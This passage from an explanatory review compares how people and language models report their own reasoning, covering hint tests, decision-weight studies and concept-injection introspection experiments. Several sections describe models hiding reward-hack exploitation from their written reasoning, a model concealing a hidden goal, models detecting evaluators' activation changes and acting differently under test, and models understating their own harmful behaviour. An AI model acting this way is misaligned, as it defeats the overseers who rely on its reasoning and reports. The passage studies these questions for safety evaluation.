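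Two older experiments that Ericsson and Simon discuss resemble a hint test. In 1931 Maier gave people a hint while they worked on a puzzle whose solution involved making a pendulum. Those who said the solution had come to them in a single step did not report the hint, while everyone who described several steps did. In 1935 Rees and Israel gave people a long series of anagrams scrambled in the same simple way. When an anagram had two solutions, people chose the one that fitted the pattern but did not report noticing any pattern. Similarly, the models followed the position of the right answers without mentioning it.

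The experiments show that people can also leave out an influence that an experimenter planted, but they don't give a rate comparable to the models' 69.7%. Maier's hint was helpful rather than misleading, and people described their solutions afterwards instead of thinking aloud. What people report also depends on how researchers ask. In several studies of word learning, people's answers to vague questions at the end suggested that they were unaware of the linking words that had helped them. But when Dean and Martin (1966) showed people each word again and asked what had come to mind, most reported at least one link.

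A chain of thought also differs from thinking aloud, which Ericsson and Simon concluded need not change a person's thoughts. A model uses the text it has written so far to produce the next word, so its written reasoning can be part of how it solves the problem. In this respect it is closer to a pupil's rough working. Nobody expects rough working to include every influence on the answer, and a pupil who copied from a neighbour would be unlikely to mention it there.

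Researchers could still usefully compare people and models by giving both the same questions and hints, recording people as they think aloud, and applying the same scoring rules. For a fair comparison, they would estimate rates for both by comparing groups of attempts, because they can't observe individual switches in people. They could also add a condition from *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), which told models to look for hints and state whether they would follow them. If people also mentioned hints far more often under this instruction, much of their earlier silence would come from not thinking the hint worth mentioning.

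Using a language model to play the human participants would be cheaper but unreliable. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared models' imitations of learners thinking aloud with real learners' words, and its subtitle calls the imitations "Overly Coherent, Verbose, and Confident".

### Written reasoning as a safety monitor

The hint tests support the conclusion that reading a model's written reasoning is an incomplete safety check. Someone who reads it to catch bad behaviour needs to know how often it leaves out something important, and that rate doesn't depend on how much people leave out of their own explanations. The tests have no human baseline, however, so they can't support the conclusion that models explain themselves worse than people do.

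Models can leave out a great deal where monitoring matters most. Young reports that when Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for exploiting a hint during training, the models learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Gema and colleagues had two other models monitor transcripts to detect whether an answer followed the user's preference. Seeing the reasoning as well as the answer detectably helped the newer monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the preference had come in the user's message. The post on nudged reasoning describes informal tests in which even leading models often accepted flawed reasoning about questions they could easily answer correctly.

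METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that most safety analyses may not need reasoning that is faithful in every case. It compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that models use for tasks requiring memory or planning. A model can follow the professor without writing anything down, but working out a long plan that way would be much harder. Monitors are therefore more likely to catch a complicated scheme than a slight bias repeated over many decisions. They also need to see the full reasoning, because in more than half of Young's cases the final answer left out a hint that the model had apparently mentioned in its thinking.

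## Reporting what weighed in a decision

In a hint test, researchers plant one influence and look for its effect. A choice between two flats involves many influences that nobody planted, such as rent, size and noise. Psychologists can estimate how much each attribute counted by recording many choices, then compare the estimate with the chooser's own account. Researchers have done this with people and with language models, and the psychologist Adam Morris worked on both studies.

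### Inferring weights from choices

The usual model of such choices gives each attribute a weight and adds up the results:

value = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + ... + *w*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub>

Here *x* is how a home scores on an attribute and *w* is how much the chooser cares about that attribute. The chooser usually picks the home with the higher total. Someone who keeps choosing the larger home even when it is noisier must give size more weight than quiet. Given enough choices, a computer can find the weights that best fit them. The chooser then rates how much each attribute mattered, and the researchers correlate these ratings with the fitted weights. In this invented example, the correlation is 0.81.

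| Attribute | Weight fitted to the choices | Weight the chooser reports |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Quiet | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Kitchen | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Light | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Parking | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The chooser knows that size mattered most but wrongly thinks the kitchen mattered more than quiet. A person can therefore make a noticeable mistake even when the correlation is about 0.8.

Studies of this kind from the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone adds up all the attributes. Many people instead take shortcuts, such as deciding based on a single attribute, giving equal weight to everything they care about, or noting which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. A researcher who fits the wrong model gets the wrong weights, and may then conclude that a chooser's accurate report is mistaken.

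### How well people did

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, allowed for these shortcuts. They analysed data from 723 American adults in three samples, each of whom made 100 choices between two options described by nine attributes in a table. Two samples chose between imaginary rental homes, and the third chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. The instructions told people to notice how they were choosing, but didn't say that anyone would ask them about it.

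The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on one attribute, which makes a perfect correlation easy to achieve. Without them, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

The long series of choices may have encouraged people to simplify. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, warn that asking for 100 or more choices can tire people and push them towards strategies they would not normally use. Their method needs only 14 choices, each among three homes.

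People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had and had not used, compared with 17% expected from guessing. Individual accuracy on the tests ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who described themselves as more introspective were not reliably more accurate.

### What an observer could have worked out

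A person can report their weights accurately without looking inward, by remembering what they chose and drawing the obvious conclusion. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people's explanations rest largely on such inferences and on common theories of behaviour. To test this, Morris and colleagues recruited another 600 people as observers and, after exclusions, analysed the answers of 421, bringing the total to 1,144. Each observer saw all the choices of one earlier participant, clicked the same option each time, and then answered the same questions about that person. Unlike the original choosers, the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

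The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which is 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the choosers'. This suggests that people have privileged access to their own choices, or information that an onlooker lacks. But observers can be quite accurate without that access, so the choosers' 0.80 for homes doesn't measure introspection alone.

People may have privileged information about their choices from past experience rather than from watching themselves decide. For example, someone may already know from past moves that they hate small homes. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap in accuracy between choosers and observers, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled their chooser in age, race and other respects. They accept that their data cannot rule it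 out.

The team also described the home experiment to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the scientists expected a correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of them. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average of 0.32. The scientists' average prediction for the shortcuts, 36%, was almost exactly right.

The experts underrated how well people can report their own weights, which is the opposite of the mistake Buckner calls anthropofabulation. Underrating human self-knowledge can make a model look better than it should. A model whose reports correlated at 0.54 with its choices would do better than the experts expected of people, but much worse than the people who took the test.

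The result may depend on the tables, since Morris and colleagues point out that most real choices don't come with their attributes labelled in a table, and that people may be less aware of influences that nobody has named for them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied a less tidy case, in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. People who prioritised a quality tended to favour models that other participants saw as strong on it, but they did not favour responses that scored higher on measures of that quality taken from the text itself. Length and formatting, which the survey never mentioned, were at least as closely related to the ratings as those measures.

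These people had stated general priorities in advance rather than reporting how they had just chosen. Their concrete requests were more informative, since those who asked for shorter answers in written comments did give length less weight in their ratings. People may therefore report their weights more accurately when the report and the measurement describe the same thing, as they did with the tables of homes.

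### The same method with models

A model asked how it weighs the features of a condo could repeat what most people like. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, prevented this by giving models random preferences. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices made by 100 characters. Each character chose between items of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth or refrigerators for Thor. Every option had five attributes, and each character's weights were random numbers between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training examples included the choices but not the weights.

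The models learned the preferences well: the weights fitted to their new choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. These reports correlated with the weights the models used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. After the researchers showed the models correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

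Models without the preference training scored close to zero, at 0.10 and −0.01. These scores compare the original models' reports with the weights of the *trained* models, which the original models had never acquired. The comparison only rules out lucky guessing from general knowledge. It doesn't measure what ordinary models know about their own weights.

Another experiment tested preferences that nobody had implanted. The models chose for new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, so they had to rely on their existing assumptions about what the character would like. Their reports correlated with their choices at 0.46 and 0.40, rising to 0.71 and 0.70 after the training in self-report. This experiment is the closest match to the human one, but common sense could explain much of the accuracy. For example, the assumption that people prefer cheap cereal would lead a model both to choose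 cheap cereal and to report that price mattered.

Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting. Two members of the team, Morris and Plunkett, explain in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025) how training might produce accurate reports without introspection. The examples could teach a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth and, separately, to describe Macbeth as someone who likes low ceilings. The description would then be true but would not depend on whatever produces the choices. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel likewise note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge. A person who says "I hate small homes" from memory is also reporting stored knowledge. Such knowledge can be good evidence until behaviour changes or the situation is new, which is when a safety researcher would most want an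 accurate report.

### Why the correlations cannot be ranked

Plunkett and colleagues write that their trained models reach accuracy similar to people's. The models' 0.74 and 0.75 look close to the human 0.80, but the two studies differ in many ways.

| | People, Morris and colleagues | Models, Plunkett and colleagues, main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Nine | Five |
| Preferences | The person's own | Random, for 100 characters |
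| Ways of choosing considered | Weighted sum and several shortcuts | Weighted sum |
| Earlier choices | In the person's memory | Not in the conversation |
| Reports | One set per person | Average of ten per character |
| Practice in reporting | None | None at first, then 50 examples |
| Correlation | One per person, then averaged | All 500 weights pooled |

The last row alone could change the ranking. In this invented example, two choosers each report three weights.

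| Chooser A: used, then reported | Chooser B: used, then reported | Average of the two correlations | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 70, 60, then 60, 70, 80 | −60, −70, −80, then −80, −70, −60 | −1 | 0.97 |
| 10, 20, 30, then 70, 80, 90 | 70, 80, 90, then 10, 20, 30 | 1 | −0.86 |

In the first row, both choosers get the order of their weights exactly backwards, but pooling raises their scores because they know whether the weights are positive or negative. In the second, both get the order right, but pooling lowers their scores because they use the scale differently.

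Morris and colleagues also published a regression on all participants' weights together, which is closer to the method used for the models. It gave 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films, or 0.44, 0.58 and 0.43 without the people who used a single attribute. The statistic still differs from the models' because it lets the relationship vary between people and between attributes. But changing the method was enough to move the human results from above the trained models' to level with them or below.

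The correlations also depend on how the weights are spread. When weights are spread evenly from −100 to 100, someone who knows only whether each is positive or negative, and reports 100 or −100 accordingly, gets a correlation of about 0.87. A model that did this and got the direction right 81% of the time would score about 0.54, and one that was right 93% of the time would score about 0.74. The correlations alone therefore don't show how much information the models' reports contained about the size of their weights. For homes, common sense is enough to guess many of the directions, since few people want more traffic outside.

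People had the advantage of remembering their choices. The observers, who had little information besides those choices, reached about 0.63 for homes. The models had no earlier choices to consult. Their prompt showed a pair of options and asked how heavily they had weighted each attribute "while making your decision", but told them not to give the decision. They also had to keep 100 sets of unfamiliar preferences apart. But averaging ten reports removed some of the models' random errors, and no person in the study practised with correct answers.

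### A test that would allow a ranking

A fair test would give people and models the same tables and the same number of choices. For implanted preferences, both would learn from examples how a fictional client chooses condos, without seeing the client's weights. For natural preferences, both would choose as they liked. Either way, they would make one report straight after choosing, with the record in view, and another without it. The model could make the second report in a new conversation, while people, who can't erase their memories, could make it a week later, after choosing for several other clients.

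Both groups should also have the same chance to practise reporting, and the researchers should fit the same shortcuts to both and publish averaged and pooled correlations for single reports. They would also have to repeat some of the choices to check how reliably they can estimate each chooser's weights. If two estimates of the same chooser's weights correlate at only 0.8, even a perfect report would be expected to correlate with an estimate at only about 0.89 (the square root of 0.8), and this ceiling may differ between people and models.

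Most importantly, each chooser would need observers who see the same choices. A chooser's lead over an observer measures privileged access better than a raw correlation does, because the observer faces the same attributes and the same obvious directions. The observers would have to be equally capable for both groups, since a good observer makes any chooser look less self-aware.

Observer tests on models have so far used other tasks, and the results are mixed. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When a model saw its own record in other situations, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what it did. Claude Sonnet 4, predicting the model's behaviour from the same record, reached 0.28. When models saw the exact test questions, they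 did no better at predicting themselves (0.24) than when asked about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28). The newest models were no better than older ones at identifying which tendencies were their own.

This is the reverse of the human result, although predicting how often one will give in to a user is a different skill from reporting the weights behind a choice. Claude Sonnet 4 may also be a better forecaster than some of the models it was predicting. But a difference in forecasting skill would not explain why the models gained nothing from reading their own record rather than another model's. When asked about themselves, the models also understated harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points compared with their answers about AI in general.

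*Would this change your answer?* reports that training improved models' predictions of whether an edit to a prompt would change their response. For example, renaming a function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the number of times Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the function's range from 26 in 30 attempts to one in 30. The researchers do not claim that the improved predictions show introspection, and another model might learn as much from the same examples. Binder and colleagues (2024) had earlier compared models with outside observers, and found that models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models could. It is therefore not settled whether models have the advantage over observers that humans have.

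### What changes inside the network

Researchers can look for the link between a choice and a report more directly in a network than in a person. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (October 2026) repeated the random-preference experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models, in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They left the original network unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on the characters' choices but never on reports.

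The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to weigh attributes as intended before it could accurately report the weights it used. Early in training, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it used. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Atkinson and colleagues calculated a correlation for each character and averaged them, as in the human study, but with five attributes.

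A network processes text in a series of layers. To find where the preferences were stored, the team switched off the adapter layer by layer and noted when the choices and reports stopped following the intended weights. In the later version, they stopped five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the preferences had moved to a point where the network's existing mechanisms for describing things could use them.

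The researchers tested this idea on a model with 14 billion parameters and 40 layers, which after ordinary training chose well but could not report accurately. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports markedly more accurate, while training only later layers produced reports that were unrelated to its choices or tended to contradict them. This is better evidence than the comparison of two stages of training, because the researchers varied which layers they trained and accuracy changed accordingly.

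The team then asked whether choosing and reporting used the same parts of the adapter. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters. They trained both adapters in a pair on the same character, but added one to the early version of the large model and the other to the later version. Both adapters chose well, but only the one on the later version reported accurately. The team estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the average similarity between the two tasks was 0.34 for the adapters that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the adapters that reported accurately, but on layer 49 in the others.

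This is evidence against causal bypassing in the accurate reporters, since a report that shares mechanisms with the choice is less likely to be a separately learned description. But all the accurate adapters were on the later version and all the inaccurate ones were on the early version, so some of the difference may come from other effects of longer training. Within the early version alone, characters with more similar profiles had more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.20.

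The pattern also varies between models. The versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well, but by the end their reports tended to contradict their choices. Atkinson and colleagues cannot yet explain this. The larger of two Gemma-4 models from Google could learn to report accurately, and its preferences also lay in earlier layers, but unlike in Qwen3, accuracy did not develop late.

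Test conditions also matter. In the one run where the researchers let the large Qwen3 model reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. The early version may therefore have been able to work out its preferences when it had time to think, perhaps by imagining a few choices and inferring the weights from them, much as a human observer would.

The similarity scores of accurate and inaccurate adapters overlap, so the method can distinguish groups of adapters but not reliably judge a single one. A low score is weak evidence against a report. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate adapter with a low score could be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right weights for reasons unconnected to its choices.

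## Reporting a concept inserted into the network

A correct confabulator would keep giving the same report even if the state it describes changed, so researchers can test for one by changing the state. They can do this directly in a network by adding the activity that represents a concept while the model works on something else. They then ask the model whether it notices anything. Lindsey (2026) tried this on nine of Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

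Concept injection adds a pattern representing a concept to a network's activations, the long list of numbers that represents what the network is processing at each layer. For example, to get a rough pattern *v* for bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Meanwhile, Lindsey changed the activations *h* at one layer to *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength, or added nothing on control trials. The prompt was the same in both cases, so the model could not get the answer from the text.

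A successful reply had to be coherent, report an injected thought and name the right concept. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, because a model that has already written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own words that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, released in 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. The standard versions of the models reported no injected thoughts in 100 control trials, so the true false-positive rate could still be up to about 3%.

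When the injection was weak, the models usually failed to detect the concept. When it was strong, the concept dominated the output, and a model with "vegetables" injected wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Sometimes a model denied the thought while showing its influence, as in the reply "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Detection also depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept.

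In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an unrelated word into the conversation as the model's own reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the matching concept before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the reply had no such effect, so the answer depended partly on the model's earlier activations. In the swapped-photograph experiments, people also made up reasons, but the experimenters could change only what people saw, not what they remembered choosing.

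### Four criteria and the human evidence

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. They are meant for models, but one can ask whether anyone has shown that people meet them.

| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence from injection | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report describes the state correctly | Lindsey chose the concept, so the answer is known | Researchers can compare reported decision weights with choices, but have no answer key for a passing thought |
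| Grounding | The report would change if the state did | Adding the pattern changes the answer | Anaesthetics and brain stimulation change reports, but researchers know the state mainly from the report |
| Internality | The state affects the report without going through earlier output | The model reports a thought before naming it | Choosers report their weights better than observers do, but may rely on past experience |
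| Metacognitive representation | The system registers that it is in the state, and does not just voice it | Indirect, because a yes-or-no answer needs an extra step | Disputed |

Lindsey illustrates the fourth criterion with a model that researchers have pushed towards the word "love". If asked what it is thinking about, the model might begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" only because that word is now the most likely. Its report would be true, but the model would not have recognised anything about itself. This shortcut is harder when the model is asked whether it detects an unexpected thought, but Lindsey accepts that the experiments do not directly demonstrate a metacognitive representation.

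Research has not settled the matter for people either. Singh and colleagues point out that a person's confidence can track their accuracy even if they have no separate representation of their own state, since strong evidence can make an answer both correct and confident. They also mention the philosopher Alex Byrne's view that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. To say whether they believe it will rain, for example, they think about the clouds. If Byrne is right, many ordinary reports of belief would arguably fail Lindsey's fourth criterion.

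Researchers cannot repeat the injection test on a person. Ferrara (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that they cannot set a specific representation in someone's head and ask about it, so they have to work through what the person sees or hears. The nearest counterpart is electrical stimulation during brain surgery. In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget and colleagues (2009) stimulated the brains of seven awake patients. Stimulating one part of the right parietal cortex gave patients a strong desire to move their left hand, arm or foot. With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved, although sensors detected no muscle activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex made patients move, but they firmly denied having moved.

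These reports are good evidence of grounding, because what patients said changed when the surgeons changed the activity in their brains. They are much weaker evidence of accuracy. The surgeons chose where to stimulate and how much current to use, but relied on the patient's description to learn which intention they had produced. They could check reports of movement independently, and patients sometimes reported movements they hadn't made and missed ones they had. The tasks also differed. Patients described a wish to move, whereas Lindsey's models had to report that a thought had been put there, so a model that only said it wanted to talk about bread would have failed. The surgery therefore doesn't provide a human success rate to compare with the 20%.

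### Interference or just something odd

In Lindsey's test, "someone has altered my activations" and "something about my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials on which they left the activations alone and suggested a concept in the prompt, for instance by telling the model it was obsessed with that concept. They used open models because outsiders cannot alter Claude's activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false positives and a fair number of detections, but they also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. When the researchers added "textual manipulation" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish it from an injected thought.

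The first result may partly reflect the choice of answers, since a model that registered something odd had no other way to report it. The second is harder to dismiss, and it weakens the claim that these models detect interference as such. But people often notice a state without knowing its source. Someone may notice that their heart is racing, for example, without knowing whether coffee or worry is the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. They conclude that the injection test cannot establish such monitoring, but they do not claim to have shown that models lack it.

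Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, tested whether models would report any disturbance at all. They listed ten words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and had the model name the position or answer "none". Only the first word of the answer counted, so the model could not use its own earlier output as a clue. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, while guessing among the positions would give 10%. The models also named a position in 11% to 37% of trials with no injection. When the researchers injected random patterns of the same size, the models found the right position at most 7% of the time and reported an injection no more often than when nothing was injected.

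Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a generic anomaly detector. However, they had first searched the vocabulary for the 300 concepts that each model located best, and they didn't search random patterns in the same way. A detector that responds only to certain kinds of anomaly could produce the same results. In two of the models, the injection also worked best right after the first layer, where the network has barely begun to process the words, so it may resemble an altered input more than an altered thought. But when the researchers replaced a word in the text with the concept's name and injected nothing, the models rarely picked out its position, so they weren't simply spotting an odd word.

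The study also traced how attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another, contribute to the report. A group of "gate" heads affected whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer affected which position it named. When the researchers gave the two groups signals from injections at different positions, the model named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. When the gate heads received the signal for "no injection", the model answered "none" much more often, even if the router heads still carried a location. This indirectly supports Lindsey's fourth criterion, because the injected pattern did not turn straight into an answer.

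### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model that answers "no" may still have registered the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), to which Lindsey contributed, found that Gemma 3 27B has features that produce "no" by default. An injected concept activates other features, which suppress the default. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

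The default "no" comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Afterwards, it made no false reports but missed most injections. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts as they learn to refuse requests. When they removed the internal direction associated with refusal, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false positive rate rose from zero to 7.3%. The model detected and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

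The wording of a prompt can matter as much as training. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters during one turn of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it in the next turn. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. Even in conditions where the model answered "no", a signal of the injection was visible in the late layers, though it faded in the last two or three.

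The document lowered the accuracy of at least one model, Llama-3.3-70B, from 75.2% to 37.9%. Injection also raised the Qwen model's probability of saying "yes" to some confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. General uncertainty may therefore explain part of the effect, but it cannot explain all of it, because the model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. Under the best prompt, the model almost always identified "programming" but never identified "cats" or "bread".

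Ferrara asked eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters whether something had altered their computation. Across thousands of paired trials, their answers were no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5007. But a simple classifier that read the activations detected the alteration 95.8% of the time in one model and 75% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. One model gave the same answer every time but was less confident when Ferrara had altered its computation. People showed a similar gap between what they registered and what they reported when their pupils widened at a swapped picture but they said nothing. The small models in Zou's study did better partly because the researchers had selected the layer, strength and concepts that worked best.

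### What an outsider could predict

Researchers have also looked for introspection without injecting anything. In one kind of test, they sort sentences into two groups according to the activations each sentence produces in a model, then show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that a right answer often doesn't require access to the activations. On two such tests, simple classifiers given only the input words, before the network had processed them, did about as well as the models or better. In the first test, the sentences described good and bad behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that one loves or hates her, so a model could often guess the label from the meaning. When the researchers broke the link between labels and meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always giving the more common label.

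This result shows that a model can describe an internal state correctly without accessing it. The result does not apply to Lindsey's test, where the input is the same with and without an injection.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with a second model's predictions of that behaviour. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second letter of its reply to a certain prompt would be, and trained another model on the same facts about the first. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More training did not close the gap. When the researchers later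 changed GPT-4o's behaviour without telling it about the change, its predictions matched the new behaviour (35.4%) more often than the old (21.7%).

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by self-simulation. When asked for the second letter of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount", a model may internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why the models could not predict the main character of a story they would write, since a story is too long to produce internally in one step. Critics can also object that a model that runs its usual process and reports the result has an advantage over outsiders but may not represent anything about its own state. Lindsey would call this self-modelling and keep "introspection" for access to current internal states.

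People probably simulate themselves too, as when they are asked what they would order in a restaurant and imagine reading the menu. Anyone who refuses to count self-simulation as introspection in a model should also refuse to count it in a person. Self-simulation is still a useful source of self-knowledge. But the models' advantage in predicting their own behavior did not extend to whether they would abandon an answer when a user questioned it, which matters for safety. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

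A model may also predict its own behavior better than an outsider can simply because the outsider is less similar to it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controlled for how similar two models' internal predictions were and, according to Lindsey's summary, found no further advantage for a model predicting itself.

### How much introspection requires

Whether any of this counts as introspection depends on the definition. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do, so this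 report does not meet the definition.

Comșa and Shanahan then asked Gemini to write a sentence and judge whether its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. At a high setting, the model wrote of "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and correctly answered "high". They count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the answer. Their definition fits theories on which people know their own minds by interpreting themselves much as they interpret others. It conflicts with Lindsey's internality criterion, because the model inferred the setting from its own output.

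Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that the lightweight account misses what is essential. The first of three objections is that introspection needs a subject who persists over time, with memories, beliefs and desires that causally connect one moment to the next. A chatbot has only a written record of the conversation, which it rereads at each step. Applied strictly, this standard would also raise doubts about whether some people can introspect. A patient with severe amnesia may remember nothing of the past few minutes and still report a headache. Zakharova could reply that the patient's older memories and habits provide enough continuity, but the headache report doesn't seem to depend on them. Zakharova also acknowledges that some would accept that a subject can introspect even if it exists only for a moment.

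The second objection concerns whose state the report describes. If I feel hungry, I can be wrong about whether the feeling is hunger, but it makes no sense to wonder whether it is mine. Gemini could have judged the temperature just as well from another model's sentence, so it could have been wrong about whose temperature it was. Zakharova compares this to a person who rereads a paragraph they wrote and infers that they must have been anxious. The objection is a good reason not to call the temperature report introspection. It applies equally to people, who often infer that they are in a bad mood after noticing that they have snapped at everyone. It has less force against concept injection, where the evidence is not in any text that an outsider could read.

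Zakharova's last objection is that self-monitoring is too common to count as introspection. A heating system can track the temperature of each room, adjust itself and send reports to a phone, and the human body regulates sweating without introspection. Requiring more than self-monitoring excludes no ordinary case of human introspection, but it leaves the further requirement unspecified. Singh and colleagues propose one candidate, a representation of one's own state that is separate from the state itself. They add that behaviour alone cannot reveal such a representation, so a test that required one would also leave open whether most people introspect.

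### What an evaluator could rely on

A safety evaluator also needs to know how much a model's "yes" or "no" should change their mind. Suppose a model detects 20% of alterations and wrongly reports an alteration in 1% of normal conversations, a false-positive rate that Lindsey's 100 control trials cannot rule out. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 conversations.

| Conversations altered | Correct reports | False reports | Alterations missed | Chance that a "yes" is right | Chance that a "no" is wrong |
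|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 99 | 80 | 17% | 0.8% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 4,000 | 95% | 45% |

A "yes" would be a good reason to investigate, especially if alterations are common or false reports are even rarer than 1%. A "no" would be weak evidence that nothing was altered. In the first row, it would lower the chance of an alteration only from the known rate of 1% to 0.8%. Detecting more alterations doesn't help if false reports also rise. A "yes" in the first row would be right only 8% of the time with the 63.8% detection rate and 7.3% false positive rate that Macar and colleagues measured after removing refusal.

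Lindsey found that models kept missing some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for others, so asking repeatedly would help less than if the attempts were independent. Ten independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, would catch 89% of injections. Evaluators would also want to know about states that arose in training, such as a hidden goal, and nobody has shown that a model that can report an injected concept like "bread" can report those. A model might conceal such a goal, and Lindsey suggests that better introspection could make this easier. Where evaluators have access to the activations, Ferrara's results favour reading them directly over asking the model.

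Even an unreliable ability to detect changes to its activations matters when evaluators alter a model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that one proposed way to stop a model from behaving differently under test is to change its activations so that it does not recognise the test. If the model can sometimes detect the change, the evaluator can no longer assume that it is behaving as it would in ordinary use.

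## Truthfulness and lying compared with people

A model's report about its own goals is useful only if the model is honest, and many people suspect that models are not. The tests behind this suspicion measure two different things, truthfulness (saying what is true) and honesty (saying what one believes). A man who sincerely warns a friend that cracking her knuckles causes arthritis has said something false without lying. If he passes on a rumour he believes is false, he is dishonest even if the rumour turns out to be true.

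### The 94% human score on TruthfulQA

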